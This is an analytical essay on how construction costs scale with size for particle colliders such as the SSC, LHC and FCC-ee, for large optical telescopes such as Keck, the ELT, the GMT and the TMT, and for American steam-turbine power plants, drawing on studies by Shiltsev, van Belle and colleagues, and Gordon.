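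His distinction between economic and technical limits is less clear for electrons, because the physics determines how fast the cost rises with energy. An electron in a ring of radius r loses energy on every turn in proportion to E⁴/r. Suppose the ring costs ar and the equipment that replaces the lost energy costs bE⁴/r. The total is lowest when the two costs are equal, and it is then 2√(ab) × E². Doubling the energy therefore quadruples the minimum cost. A larger ring is physically possible, but Panofsky and Breidenbach thought that LEP, the electron collider for which CERN dug its 27-kilometre tunnel, would probably remain the most energetic of its kind.

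### The Superconducting Super Collider

The US Department of Energy planned the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC) for collisions at 40 TeV, more than 20 times the energy of the Tevatron. At the pace of the previous decades, the energy record would have reached 40 TeV in about 2004. In 1993 the SSC was due for completion in 2001, so it would have kept the record rising at that pace.

The estimated cost of the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC) roughly doubled in five years. *Federal Research* (1993), testimony from the GAO, Congress's auditing agency, gave the last official revisions, and The Christian Science Monitor's *SSC Chronology* reported an even wider range.

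| Date | Estimate, in dollars of the day | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 5.3 billion | Webre |
| 1991 | 8.25 billion, without 1.2 billion expected from other sources | GAO |
| June 1993 | more than 11 billion | GAO |
| 1993 | 11 to 15 billion | The Christian Science Monitor |

The US Department of Energy had spent about 1.7 billion dollars on the Superconducting Super Collider when the project was 20 per cent complete. Spending had reached about 2 billion dollars by the time Congress cancelled the project in October 1993, and contractors had dug 14 miles of tunnel near Waxahachie, Texas.

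Steven Weinberg blamed Congress for stretching the schedule, and GAO's figures partly support him. Adding the $1.2 billion missing from the 1991 estimate brings it to $9.45 billion. GAO attributed another $1.6 billion to $2.4 billion to limits on annual funding, and these two additions alone bring the total to between $11 billion and $12 billion. But slow funding during construction cannot explain the earlier rise from $5.3 billion to $8.25 billion, which came before construction began in 1992.

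GAO also found poor management. The main contractor's reports did not give accurate monthly costs, and neither the contractor nor the Department recorded cost increases promptly. An earlier GAO report projected that architecture, engineering and conventional construction would finish $630 million over a $1.25 billion baseline. The Department strongly disputed that report, according to *Pessimistic Report Issued by GAO on SSC* (1993), from AIP's FYI.

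Much of the overrun was foreseeable. Webre pointed out in 1988 that the SSC's two immediate predecessors at Fermilab had cost 64 and 122 per cent more than their first estimates. Adding the average overrun of 46 per cent on the four accelerators that the Department of Energy had built in the 1980s raised the SSC's estimated cost from 4.4 to 6.4 billion dollars at 1988 prices. Even that allowance proved too small. The design called for 7,680 main superconducting magnets, but only two of the first eight prototypes had been even partially successful.

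Even a cheaper SSC would have taken a large share of the science budget. Webre expected construction to take about 600 million dollars a year, as much as all of US high-energy physics then received, for a field with 3 per cent of the country's active research scientists. Critics argued that the country could not afford both the SSC and the space station. The Department had hoped for 1.8 billion dollars from states and foreign governments, but by 1993 GAO thought the expected foreign contributions were so small that Congress would have to reconsider its own funding. Webre estimated that joining the LHC, a less powerful collider that CERN was planning, would cost the United States 1 billion dollars or less.

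These causes probably reinforced each other. Rising cost estimates made the project harder to defend, Congress provided less each year than the schedule needed, and the delay raised the estimates again. All of these explanations hold even if the finished machine could have worked, and the LHC later ran on superconducting magnets too.

### A cost formula and an affordability limit

Shiltsev, an accelerator physicist at Fermilab, looked for a rule that would price machines nobody had built. In his 2014 study he took 17 large accelerators and converted their prices to 2014 dollars and to total project cost, which includes research, staff, management and contingency. European laboratories usually quote only contracts and the labour that goes with them, and their figures are lower by a factor of 2 to 2.5. He then fitted

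total project cost = α√(L/10 km) + β√(E/1 TeV) + γ√(P/100 MW)

where L is the length of the tunnels, E the energy and P the site's electrical power. Both α and γ are 2 billion dollars. β depends on the technology: 2 billion for the superconducting magnets that steer protons round a ring, and 10 billion for superconducting cavities, which accelerate particles with radio waves. The formula matches his 17 facilities to within about 30 per cent.

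The SSC's costs in the table come from applying Shiltsev's formula to his figures for its size and power. The other two rows are his own examples. All costs are in billions of 2014 dollars.

| | Tunnels | Accelerator | Power supply | Total | Cost per TeV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LHC, if built from nothing (14 TeV, 40 km, 150 MW) | 4.0 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 14 | 1.0 |
| SSC (40 TeV, 87 km, 100 MW) | 5.9 | 12.6 | 2.0 | 20.5 | 0.5 |
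| Proposed proton collider (100 TeV, 100 km, 400 MW) | 6.3 | 20.0 | 4.0 | 30.3 | 0.3 |

The 100 TeV collider costs 70 per cent less per TeV than the LHC, a strong economy of unit scale, but more than twice as much in total. Sponsors have to consider the total because nobody can buy part of a collider.

Shiltsev estimated that the world spends roughly 3 billion dollars a year on particle physics. If at most a third of that can go to building one machine, for about a decade, the field can afford 3 × 1/3 × 10 = 10 billion dollars. The 100 TeV collider would cost three times as much, and its tunnels and power supply alone come to 10.3 billion. The LHC's cost in the table also exceeds the limit, but CERN could build it for less because it already had the tunnel and the smaller accelerators that feed it.

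The three numbers behind the limit are judgements about how governments behave. Spreading construction over 20 years would double the limit, and so would spending twice as much on physics. The number of expert staff is harder to increase quickly. Accelerator builders have a rule of thumb that one expert can sensibly spend 1 million dollars a year, so a project spending 1 billion a year would need about 1,000 experts. Shiltsev estimated that there were no more than 1,500 worldwide.

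The formula has weaknesses that its 30 per cent accuracy does not capture. Ten of the 17 facilities were designs or, like the SSC, cancelled projects, so he was partly fitting estimates rather than actual costs, and the SSC's history suggests that estimates start too low. Only five facilities used superconducting magnets, and the two largest of those, both planned for 40 TeV, never ran, so no finished machine above 14 TeV supports the formula. For simplicity, he also made the cost of power supply rise with the square root of power, although in his data it rose in proportion to power. Using his fitted values instead would add about 3 billion dollars to the 100 TeV collider. His conclusion would still hold with a 30 per cent error, which would put the price between about 21 and 39 billion dollars, at least twice his limit.

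He considered several ways of closing the gap. Reusing existing accelerators to feed the new ring might save 6 to 10 billion dollars, which is not enough. In his 2017 article he noted that China had built synchrotron light sources, which are smaller machines similar to colliders, for about a third of the cost elsewhere. If the same held for a 100 TeV collider, its price would fall to the limit. A collider for muons, which resemble electrons but are heavier and radiate far less on a curve, might reach 6 TeV for 12.9 billion dollars. Tigner's rule divides a proton machine's energy by six for comparison, so this would be equivalent to a proton machine of about 36 TeV. Muons decay within microseconds, though, and physicists still have to show that such a machine could work.

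A new technique could restart the growth in record energies, as earlier ones did. Shiltsev calculated that β would have to fall to about 0.6 billion for a 100 TeV machine to fit within 10 kilometres, 100 megawatts and 10 billion dollars. Waves in plasma, a gas of charged particles, can accelerate particles over very short distances, but he put the cost of such methods at 30 to 100 times that target or more.

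### Plans after the LHC

The LHC took the record for beam energy from the Tevatron in November 2009, when it reached 1.18 TeV, compared with the Tevatron's 0.98 TeV. If collision energies had kept growing at their pre-1990 pace, the record for collisions would have been around 100 TeV by then, the energy of the collider that Shiltsev priced at 30 billion dollars.

CERN's first priority is to upgrade the LHC to increase its luminosity, not its energy, and it expects to run the machine until 2041. On 22 May 2026 the CERN Council, which represents the member states, named the FCC-ee as its preferred successor to the LHC. The FCC-ee is an electron collider that also does not aim at higher energy. CERN Courier's *CERN Council updates the European Strategy* (2026) describes a 90.7-kilometre ring that would produce 2.7 million Higgs bosons, the particles discovered at the LHC in 2012, and far larger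 numbers of other particles. The Council hopes to decide in 2028 whether to build it, and CERN has asked its management to develop a "financially feasible funding plan" before then (CERN, 2026).

The FCC-ee's highest energy would be about 350 GeV, just enough to make pairs of top quarks. That would beat LEP's 209 GeV (104.6 GeV per beam, according to the Particle Data Group's *High-Energy Collider Parameters*, 2026) and disprove Panofsky and Breidenbach's prediction, but it would also illustrate their reasoning. The cheapest radius grows as the square of the energy, so going from 209 to 350 GeV should take a ring 2.8 times as large, and the planned ring is 3.4 times the size of LEP's. The FCC-ee would not raise the collision-energy record, because 350 GeV is a fortieth of the LHC's design energy and is still well below the LHC's figure after that is divided by six.

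Money is only part of the reason the energy record has stopped rising. Shiltsev noted in 2017 that many electron colliders had moved to lower energies since the 1990s because physicists wanted large numbers of particular particles to study. Now that the Higgs boson has been found, they also want to produce it in large numbers so they can measure it precisely. The field seems to have both run out of money and changed its goals, and the Livingston plot cannot distinguish between the two.

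Nikhef, the Dutch particle physics institute, put the cost of the FCC at 15 to 34 billion euros over several decades, depending on the scenario, in *CERN member states* (2025). The lower figure is presumably for the electron collider alone, which would not set an energy record. Shiltsev's formula had given 10.4 billion dollars for an earlier 80-kilometre version, almost exactly his limit.

China has a similar proposal, the Circular Electron–Positron Collider (CEPC), but will not consider it for the national plan for 2026 to 2030, according to CERN Courier's *CEPC matures, but approval is on hold* (2025). The project's leader, Wang Yifang, intends to resubmit it in 2030. If CERN's members approve the FCC before then, his institute will drop the CEPC and seek to join the European project.

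Either tunnel could later hold a proton collider, and CERN's could eventually produce collisions at 100 TeV. But the electron collider would come first, and it could start in the 2040s and has a 15-year programme. Under that plan, the LHC's energy record would stand until about 2060 or later.

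## Telescope costs fitted against aperture

Astronomers have built far more large telescopes than physicists have built large colliders, and the *aperture*, D, the diameter of the main mirror or lens, describes a telescope's size fairly well. Researchers can therefore fit a cost exponent mostly to finished machines, which Shiltsev could not do for accelerators.

### What a wider mirror buys

A mirror of diameter D collects light in proportion to its area, or D², and the smallest angle it can resolve is proportional to λ/D, where λ is the wavelength of the light. Doubling the diameter collects four times as much of a star's light and shrinks the star's image to a quarter of the area, so the amount of background glow mixed in with the image stays the same. For a faint star, the exposure time needed for a given precision therefore falls 16-fold, in proportion to 1/D⁴.

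Air turbulence usually spoils the gain in sharpness. It blurs stars to about half an arcsecond in visible light, roughly 50 times the finest angle a 10-metre mirror could resolve. Astronomers can remove much of the blur with *adaptive optics*, in which a computer keeps reshaping a flexible mirror to compensate for the turbulence. Nelson and Mast calculated in *Giant Optical Devices* that the number of moving points behind that mirror must grow as D² and the computing speed as D⁴. Without the correction, doubling the aperture cuts the exposure time only fourfold.

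They listed record apertures of 1.5 metres in 1908, 2.5 in 1918, 5 in 1948 and 10 in 1993. The 5-metre mirror belongs to the Hale telescope in California and the 10-metre one to the first Keck telescope in Hawaii. A 6-metre Soviet telescope held the record in between. The record had grown by about 2.2 per cent a year over four centuries, doubling every 31 years. On that trend, a 39-metre telescope would arrive in about 2054. The European Extremely Large Telescope (ELT), with its 39-metre mirror, should start work in 2029, 25 years earlier, according to *This giant telescope could discover habitable exoplanets and secrets of our universe*, a Space.com article from April 2026. Its mirror would be nearly four times as wide as those of the 10-metre telescopes, whereas earlier steps had roughly doubled the aperture.

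### Costs before and after 1980

The best-known cost exponents come from van Belle, Meinel and Meinel (2021), in *The Scaling Relationship Between Telescope Cost and Aperture Size*, a paper first presented in 2004. They collected published construction costs for about thirty telescopes, the oldest from 1897, and converted them to 2000 dollars. They included the mirror, structure, dome and essential site work, but not instruments or operations. They also left out money that some observatories spend after construction to make a telescope meet its original specification, because they couldn't separate it from running costs.

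In separate fits, cost grew as D^2.77 for telescopes built before 1980 and as D^2.46 for those built afterwards, where D is the aperture diameter. The later fit excludes three giant telescopes with mirrors made of several pieces and two cheap telescopes that can point at only part of the sky.

If capacity means collecting area, halving these figures gives a cost-capacity exponent n of 1.39 before 1980 and 1.23 afterwards. Doubling the area multiplied the cost by 2.6 in the first period and by 2.3 in the second. At an exponent of 1.23, each extra square metre costs 23 per cent more than the average cost per square metre of the existing area, and that average rises by 17 per cent with every doubling of area.

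As with accelerators, whether there are economies of scale depends on how performance is measured. For faint stars seen through perfect adaptive optics, output grows as D⁴, so cost would grow as output to the power 2.46/4, or about 0.6, as in the six-tenths rule. Larger telescopes would then cost less per star measured, even though they cost more per square metre of mirror. The 0.6 exponent is too favourable, though, because the costs exclude instruments, and because adaptive optics becomes much harder as mirrors grow.

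### Domes, steel and cheaper designs

Van Belle and colleagues attributed the high exponents to the need to protect a telescope from weather and support it against gravity. The volume of the dome that shelters the telescope grows as the cube of the telescope's length. The structure behind the mirror must hold it in shape while the telescope tilts, and a wider mirror needs a deeper structure, so the structure's volume also tends to grow as D³. Nelson and Mast added that when a structure is enlarged in every dimension, its sag under its own weight grows as the square of its size.

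Designers can avoid the worst of this. The Keck telescope's moving parts weigh 250 tons, and simply scaling them up for a 100-metre telescope would give 250,000 tons. The 100-metre Green Bank radio telescope weighs 8,000 tons. However, a radio dish can tolerate larger errors in its shape because radio waves are much longer than light waves.

Telescopes built since 1980 are also more compact. Most older ones turned on an axis parallel to the Earth's and had thick mirrors with long focal lengths. Computer control made it possible to use simpler mounts, which turn on a vertical and a horizontal axis, and to keep thin mirrors in shape. The Hale telescope's focal length is 3.3 times its aperture, and Keck's is 1.8 times. Since the dome's volume is proportional to the cube of the telescope's length, the shorter focal length alone would reduce that volume by 84 per cent at the same aperture.

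Keck's designers also replaced the single large mirror with segments 1.8 metres across, which sensors and motors keep aligned. Small segments can be thinner, which saves glass and reduces the weight the structure has to carry. A 10-metre telescope on the post-1980 line for single mirrors would have cost about 250 million dollars at 2000 prices. Keck cost 139 million, and a similar Spanish telescope cost 95 million.

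Van Belle and colleagues concluded that each new family of designs had cut the cost of a given aperture by a factor of two or three, and expected future ones to leave the exponent unchanged. *Genesis of the James Webb Space Telescope Architecture* (2025) similarly states that new technology lowers the cost of a given size, but that cost still depends on diameter. At an exponent of 2.46, doubling the aperture multiplies the cost by 5.5, or by roughly two to three with a new family of designs. For the same budget, the new designs would allow a mirror only 33 to 56 per cent wider.

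Some telescopes cost less because they can do less. The Hobby-Eberly Telescope in Texas cannot tilt up and down, which limits the sky it can see. It and a South African telescope based on it cost a fifth or a sixth as much as others of comparable size, according to *Scenarios of future annual carbon footprints of astronomical research infrastructures* (2024).

### How far to trust the exponents

The exponent for telescopes built since 1980 is fairly well established. A straight-line fit to the logarithms of cost and aperture for the 14 single-mirror telescopes in van Belle and colleagues' main table gives 2.4, with a standard error of 0.2. Grosson, Lokhorst and McConnachie included newer telescopes in *Exploring the trade-space of distributed aperture telescopes for faint-object spectroscopy* (2026) and found 2.5 ± 0.2.

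The pre-1980 exponent of 2.77 is much less certain. The same fit to the ten pre-1980 telescopes in the table gives 1.3. Without the Yerkes telescope of 1897, which uses a lens, it gives 2.5 with a standard error of 1.0. Neither result is 2.77, so van Belle and colleagues presumably used a slightly different selection. Most of these telescopes were between 3 and 5 metres wide, a narrow range for measuring a slope, and telescopes of similar size differed widely in cost. A European 3.6-metre telescope cost 104 million dollars at 2000 prices, while a British 3.8-metre one cost 11 million. The apparent fall from 2.77 to 2.46 could easily be chance.

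Decades earlier, Aden Meinel, one of van Belle's co-authors, had reported a lower exponent, close to 2.0, for telescopes "of comparable sophistication" between 0.4 and 5 metres wide (Meinel 1979, *Cost Scaling Laws Applicable To Very Large Optical Telescopes*). If larger telescopes also tend to be more elaborate, a fit to aperture alone will count the cost of the extra features as an effect of size. But Meinel's method did not predict later prices well. He expected a 25-metre telescope to cost 130 million dollars, or about 530 million at 2025 prices. The Giant Magellan Telescope, which is about that wide, is expected to cost five times the 2025-price figure.

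The engineers of the planned Thirty Meter Telescope (TMT) used their detailed cost estimate to calculate how the total would change with mirror size, and got an exponent of only 1.2. Varying one design on paper holds the date, technology and level of sophistication constant, which no historical comparison can do. But it probably also keeps many costs fixed, such as management and software, that builders of a much larger telescope would have to reconsider. Nobody has tested the result by building the same design at another size.

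Grosson and colleagues also fitted the segmented telescopes separately and got an exponent of 2.0 ± 0.3. That would mean segmented mirrors had made cost rise more slowly with aperture, as well as lowering it overall, contrary to what van Belle and colleagues expected. However, the fit uses only seven telescopes, and the three largest are unfinished. Removing the ELT raises the exponent to 2.4, while removing all three unfinished telescopes lowers it to 1.7.

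| Telescopes | Estimated by | Cost grows as | Exponent n for area | Cost per square metre when aperture doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built before 1980 | van Belle and colleagues | D^2.77 | 1.39 | up 71% |
| Single mirrors since 1980 | van Belle and colleagues | D^2.46 | 1.23 | up 38% |
| Comparable sophistication, 0.4 to 5 m | Meinel | about D^2.0 | 1.0 | no change |
| Segmented mirrors | Grosson and colleagues | D^2.0 | 1.0 | no change |
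| Arrays of small telescopes | Grosson and colleagues | D^1.81 | 0.91 | down 12% |
| Resized versions of the TMT | its engineers | D^1.2 | 0.6 | down 43% |

The arrays are an example of economy of numbers. Grosson and colleagues, who want to build one, simulated observations of a large, faint galaxy and found that 500 half-metre telescopes costing 60 million dollars in total could match an 8.2-metre telescope costing about 500 million. But the array resolves no finer detail than a single half-metre telescope, so it can replace a large telescope only where sharpness does not matter. The exponent for arrays comes from four projects, most of them unbuilt.

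A regression on a few dozen telescopes, nearly all different from each other, can support a claim such as "twice the aperture costs four to seven times as much". It is a poor guide to telescopes ten times wider than any in the sample, because exponents of 2.0 and 2.46 then give prices that differ by a factor of about three. The effects of date and size are also hard to separate, since most of the 8-metre telescopes were finished within a few years of each other. Finally, the sample contains only funded telescopes, so if sponsors turned down the most expensive large designs, the true exponent is higher than the fitted one.

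### Forecasts for 30 and 100 metres

Van Belle and colleagues started from the existing segmented telescopes and assumed that their costs would scale with aperture by the same exponent as those of single-mirror telescopes. They predicted that a 30-metre telescope would cost 1.4 billion dollars and a 100-metre one 26 billion at 2000 prices, or 2.6 billion and 49 billion at 2025 prices.

The table compares their 30-metre forecast, scaled to the three giant telescopes now in progress, with the costs that Grosson and colleagues compiled. The Giant Magellan Telescope (GMT) is 25.4 metres across, but its seven mirrors together have the same area as a single 22-metre mirror.

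| Telescope | Equivalent aperture | Forecast, billions of 2025 dollars | Later estimate, billions of 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMT | 22 m | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| TMT | 30 m | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| ELT | 39.5 m | 5.1 | 1.6 |

The forecast for the TMT was close, and much better than the planners' own. In 2000 American astronomers expected to build a 30-metre telescope for 600 million dollars, a price that van Belle and colleagues thought would require another new family of designs. The later estimate for the TMT is equivalent to 1.6 billion dollars at 2000 prices. The other two forecasts were poor, with the GMT at twice its predicted cost and the ELT at a third of its predicted cost.

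The ELT's cost advantage may come partly from accounting differences. If its budget leaves out as much as European accelerator budgets usually do, it would cost 3.3 to 4.1 billion dollars by American accounting, still below the forecast. None of the three telescopes is finished, and their cost estimates could rise, judging by the history of accelerators.

Higher spending accounts for most of the growth in mirror area from the Hale telescope to either the ELT or the TMT. The ELT will have 60 times the Hale's mirror area for about 15 times the real cost, so spending supplies two-thirds of the growth. The TMT would have 35 times the area for 27 times the cost, which raises spending's share to more than nine-tenths. Both count as budget-driven growth, but spending on telescopes rises slowly. From the Hale in 1948 to the ELT in 2029, real spending on the record holder rises by about 3 per cent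 a year, compared with 8 per cent for accelerators.

### The money for the giants

In the late 1990s a group at the European Southern Observatory (ESO) proposed a 100-metre telescope called OWL, for Overwhelmingly Large. It would have stood 125 metres tall, according to Astronomy's *Of ELTs and OWLs*. Nelson and Mast pointed out that if a 100-metre telescope cost 1 billion dollars, a 25-metre telescope of the same design would cost about 30 million at an exponent of 2.5. They were arguing for building the smaller one first, since it would add so little to the total cost. But the 10-metre Keck had already cost several times 30 million, so the new design would have had to be much cheaper for its size. Scaling up from Keck at the same exponent gives about 44 billion dollars for 100 metres. The encyclopaedia article *Extremely large telescope* describes OWL as "passed over in favor of ELT", and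 the price was presumably one reason.

The ELT is the furthest along of the three telescopes. ESO is building it in Chile, and its construction cost is now nearly 1.5 billion euros. ESO alone pays for it, while each of the American projects depends on a consortium of universities, donors and governments. Both American projects also wanted help from the US National Science Foundation (NSF).

Together the GMT and TMT would cost about 5.6 billion dollars. TMT International Observatory's *NSB Announces Support Plans for US-ELTP* reported that in 2024 the NSF faced a limit of 1.6 billion dollars for giant telescopes, and that its governing board asked it to set up a process for choosing one. That limit would about cover what the GMT still needs, since its partners have invested more than 1 billion of the required 2.6 billion dollars. The limit was generous by the agency's standards. GAO listed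 seven other large NSF construction projects with a combined authorised cost of 2.2 billion dollars, less than the cost of either telescope.

NSF's *US ELT External Evaluation Panel Report* (2024) called at least one such telescope essential to American leadership in astronomy. The panel found both projects ready for the final design phase once they agreed on governance, according to AURA (2024), an association that speaks for the programme behind both telescopes. The NSF picked only the GMT in its May 2025 budget request, as a statement from the Giant Magellan Telescope (2025) confirmed. The agency cited budget constraints for not funding the TMT, according to Construction Briefing's *US pulls funding for US$2.4bn Hawaii space telescope*. The TMT International Observatory called the reasoning "opaque" in a later presentation.

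The GMT team expects to complete the telescope's final design by mid-2027 and hopes to start full construction in the 2028 fiscal year, if the NSF and Congress approve. Workers have dug the foundations in Chile, and 40 per cent of the components are in fabrication or assembly. GMTO Corporation's *Giant Magellan Telescope Names Daniel T. Jaffe as President* (2026) announced that two more universities had joined the project.

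### The dispute over Maunakea

Protests and a court ruling, as well as cost, have delayed the TMT. In 2009 its partners chose to build it on Maunakea, a mountain in Hawaii that many Native Hawaiians consider sacred. Protesters stopped the groundbreaking ceremony in 2014, halted construction crews in 2015 and blocked heavy equipment in 2019. Hawaii's Supreme Court cancelled the building permit in 2015 because the state had issued it before hearing all the objections, then upheld a new permit in 2018, as Kopalnia Wiedzy's *Nie chcą miliarda euro za zbudowanie teleskopu na Wyspach Kanaryjskich* recounts. In June 2026 opponents served the project with a notice to stop and a petition of more than 500,000 signatures, according to Maui Now's *Notice to Cease and Desist pursuit of TMT construction on Maunakea* (2026).

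The dispute also made the Thirty Meter Telescope more expensive. When the estimate rose from 1.4 to 2.4 billion dollars in 2020, a vice president of the project told the Honolulu Star-Advertiser that the causes were construction delay, inflation and higher world prices for some items. Fitting a cost curve to the new estimate would mean attributing all of that increase to the telescope's 30-metre aperture.

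Spain tried to solve both problems by offering another site, on the island of La Palma, and up to 1 billion euros. According to Diario de Avisos' *La Palma se queda sin el Telescopio de Treinta Metros* (2026), 400 million would come from a government agency and up to 300 million each from two public banks, which had not yet approved their shares. The TMT had reportedly secured pledges of 2 billion dollars towards a cost of about 3 billion, so the offer appeared large enough to cover the gap. In September 2026 the partners failed to reach the consensus needed to accept it. In a statement published in Diario de Avisos' *Robert Kirshner, director del TMT, tras descartar La Palma* (2026), the project's director blamed the difficulty of financing a telescope with several national partners and a planned life of 50 years. Some astronomers had also objected that La Palma is lower and warmer than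 Maunakea, which would harm observations in the mid-infrared.

*Thirty Meter Telescope Gets New Life With Hawaiʻi Regents' Vote* (Dayton, 2026) reported that a November 2026 vote by the University of Hawaii's regents gave the TMT a new path on Maunakea but could also set off more protests. On 2 December, the NSF moved the TMT into the final design phase. The project is not asking the agency for money at this stage, according to EconoTimes' *NSF Advances Thirty-Meter Telescope Project to Final Design Phase*. To stay in the phase, it must pass quarterly checks on its finances, governance, technical plans and site. The NSF will also examine its permits and its work with local communities before starting the final design review. Passing that review would not guarantee construction.

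## Plant statistics on steam turbines and power stations

Electric utilities bought hundreds of steam turbines, and American utilities reported each power station's fuel, staff and output to the federal government. Researchers can therefore compare large units with small ones over decades of ordinary service, which nobody can do with colliders or giant telescopes. The records cover the years when units were growing and the years after 1970, when they stopped.

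### From 5 to 1,300 megawatts

A power station that burns fuel to make steam consists of one or more *boiler-turbine-generator units*. Water boils in the boiler, the steam spins a turbine, and the turbine drives a generator. A condenser then turns the used steam back into water. Each unit can run while the others are shut down.

Engineers measure a unit's fuel efficiency by its *heat rate*, the British thermal units (Btu) of fuel it burns for each kilowatt-hour of electricity. A lower heat rate is better. At 10,000 Btu, about 34 per cent of the fuel's energy becomes electricity, a percentage called the *thermal efficiency*.

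The largest American units grew 260-fold in under 70 years, according to the sizes in Hirsh and Sovacool's *Technological Systems and Momentum Change*. The first three units in the table belonged to Samuel Insull's company in Chicago.

| Year | Large unit of its time | Average growth a year since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1905 | 5 MW | |
| 1911 | 12 MW | 16% |
| 1929 | 208 MW | 17% |
| 1965 | 1,000 MW | 4.5% |
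| 1972 | 1,300 MW | 4% |

The gap between 1929 and 1965 includes the Depression and the war. After the war, the average new unit grew by 11 per cent a year, from 118 megawatts in 1953 to 530 in 1967, according to the economist Robert Gordon's *Electric Utility Generating Equipment* (1990).

Steam temperature and pressure rose along with unit size. Hotter steam at higher pressure does more work for the same fuel but needs expensive steel alloys, which the savings from building larger units helped pay for. In 1948, three-quarters of planned units were designed for less than 1,200 pounds per square inch (psi), and over 80 per cent for less than 1,000°F. By 1977, more than 80 per cent were designed for at least 2,400 psi and nearly all for more than 1,000°F. The most advanced units were *supercritical*, meaning they ran above 3,206 psi, where water turns into dry steam without boiling. Utilities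 introduced these in 1957 and expected fuel savings of only about 2 to 5 per cent, according to *The Diffusion of New Technologies* (Rose and Joskow, 1988).

Gordon cited evidence that thermal efficiency improved little in units above 250 megawatts, so building them larger saved little fuel. Average efficiency rose from 21.7 per cent in 1948 to 32.6 per cent in 1963, and was still no higher than 33 per cent in 1985. Any savings from ordering a 1,000-megawatt unit instead of a 250-megawatt one therefore had to come mainly from lower construction and labour costs.

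The real price of electricity also fell much more slowly in the years of the largest units, by about 1 per cent a year between 1948 and 1973, compared with about 7 per cent a year between 1899 and 1948.

### Forty years of plant records

Gordon (1992), in *Forward into the Past*, assembled records of 401 American fossil-fuelled steam plants between 1948 and 1987. He used them to estimate how many workers and how much fuel a plant needed. In simplified form, his labour equation is

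log(workers) = a × log(capacity) + b × log(capacity factor) + c × (year built) + d × (year observed) + other terms

The other terms include the number of units, the type of fuel and the location. The coefficient c measures how the number of workers differs between newer and older designs of the same size, while d measures how it changes from year to year at plants of every age. If both are negative, newer designs need fewer workers and existing plants also need fewer over time. Gordon allowed c and d to change after 1968.

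After adjusting for size and capacity factor, Gordon found that the labour productivity of successive generations of plants rose by 30 per cent between 1948 and 1967, then fell by 32 per cent by 1987. Existing plants needed fewer workers each year before 1968 and more each year afterwards.

New coal plants eventually became less fuel-efficient too. Their average heat rate fell from 12,300 Btu per kilowatt-hour (28 per cent thermal efficiency) in 1948–52 to 9,500 (36 per cent) in 1963–67, then rose to 10,600 (32 per cent) by 1983–86.

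| Period | Average capacity of new plants | Output per worker in new plants, million kWh | Capacity factor of new plants | Capacity factor of all plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948–50 | 85 MW | 8.2 | 64% | 62% |
| 1957–59 | 221 MW | 22.5 | 65% | 54% |
| 1966–68 | 651 MW | 39.2 | 59% | 57% |
| 1969–71 | 578 MW | 33.9 | 48% | 57% |
| 1978–80 | 818 MW | 18.8 | 42% | 47% |
| 1986–87 | 921 MW | 12.8 | 35% | 47% |

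The capacities are for whole plants, many of which had more than one unit. Of new individual units, 58 per cent were below 50 megawatts in 1948, and 60 per cent were above 500 megawatts in 1987. In a 1990 chapter, Gordon seems to count units slightly differently and puts the share above 500 megawatts at 66 per cent in 1977. The typical new unit evidently did not grow over the next decade.

The fall in output per worker overstates how much extra labour the new plants needed, because a plant that runs less still needs most of its staff. Between 1966–68 and 1978–80, the lower capacity factor accounted for nearly half of the fall in output per worker at new plants. The rest came from staffing, which rose from about 0.13 to 0.20 workers per megawatt.

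Large plants also continued to need fewer workers per megawatt than small ones. In one version of Gordon's equation, doubling a plant's capacity cut the number of workers per megawatt by 27 per cent in 1948, 18 per cent in 1968 and 30 per cent in 1987. The reduction was smallest when the troublesome large plants were entering service.

### Telephone calls to the plant managers

Gordon then telephoned the managers of plants whose staffing was far from what his equation predicted. He spoke to 12 in 1982 and another 12 in 1990. Two-thirds of them ran plants with more workers than the equation predicted.

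The managers complained most consistently about supercritical units, which had cost more to build and maintain than expected. They described gas leaks, overheating, complicated valves and frequent false alarms. The Sammis plant in Ohio employed a steady 450 people until 1978, when three units built between 1966 and 1971 developed serious maintenance problems. By the early 1980s it employed 860. The manager of Homer City in Pennsylvania recalled that manufacturers had scaled up the features of smaller units and assured customers that the larger ones would need no extra maintenance.

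Most managers thought economies of unit scale had run out, although one put the best size at 600 to 650 megawatts and another at 1,000 to 1,100.

Other plants had more ordinary reasons for their large staffs. The Navajo plant in Arizona employed 615 people in 1978, compared with the 146 predicted by the equation. About 100 employees ran a railway that brought coal from a mine 78 miles away, and the plant was too remote to rely on outside repair contractors. Gordon noticed that managers tended to blame circumstances for large staffs and credit themselves and their workers for small ones.

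Gordon concluded that equipment makers had reached a technical frontier, and that the maintenance burden there mattered more than environmental regulation. His calculations for coal plants seem to support this strongly. Annual growth in output per worker was 5.9 percentage points lower in 1968–87 than in 1958–68. He attributed 8 points of the decline to technical design and 1.2 to the operation of existing plants, while other influences, including an unexplained remainder, offset about 3 points.

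But about four-fifths of the design figure comes from one term in the equation, which allows for large plants needing more workers with each year after 1968, regardless of when they were built. Gordon assumed that worn or badly designed equipment caused this effect, but pollution controls or stricter repair rules could also have caused it. Counting that term as an operating cause would cut design's contribution to about 1.6 points and raise operation's to 7.5. The interviews are therefore better evidence for his conclusion than this calculation is.

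Gordon also used the interviews to estimate the most that environmental rules could have contributed to the increase in employment. A simpler version of the equation implied that, by 1987, the change in the yearly trend had added about 85 per cent to employment at coal plants. No manager attributed more than 25 per cent of a plant's staff to pollution control, so he thought that environmental rules could explain at most a third of the increase. That limit leaves out rules that add labour without adding pollution-control staff. For example, the manager of the Stout plant in Indiana said that patching a leak had once taken two hours but now took two days, because contractors had to sample the air and inspectors had to visit.

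### Designing ahead of experience

The historian Richard Hirsh's *Technology and Transformation in the American Electric Utility Industry* (1989) is the fullest account of how the industry got into this position. Before the Second World War, manufacturers usually ran each larger design for some time and corrected its faults before designing the next. After the war, demand for electricity grew so fast that utilities pressed manufacturers for bigger units sooner. Manufacturers responded by planning each increase in size before they had operating experience with the last, a practice known as *design by extrapolation*.

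Suppose it takes six years to build a unit and run it long enough to discover its faults. If the average unit grows by 11 per cent a year, the units that utilities are ordering by then will be nearly twice as large. Engineers will have designed these larger units without learning anything from how the first one ran, and dozens of other units may already have the same faults.

Size directly caused some faults. In the largest turbines, a 7-pound blade had to withstand a centrifugal force of up to 33 tons, and blades twisted and cracked. A large unit also takes longer than a small one to cool before repairs and heat up afterwards, so the same fault keeps it out of service for longer. Higher temperatures caused separate problems. Steam 100 degrees hotter than in a typical 1950s unit made corrosion fifty times as active.

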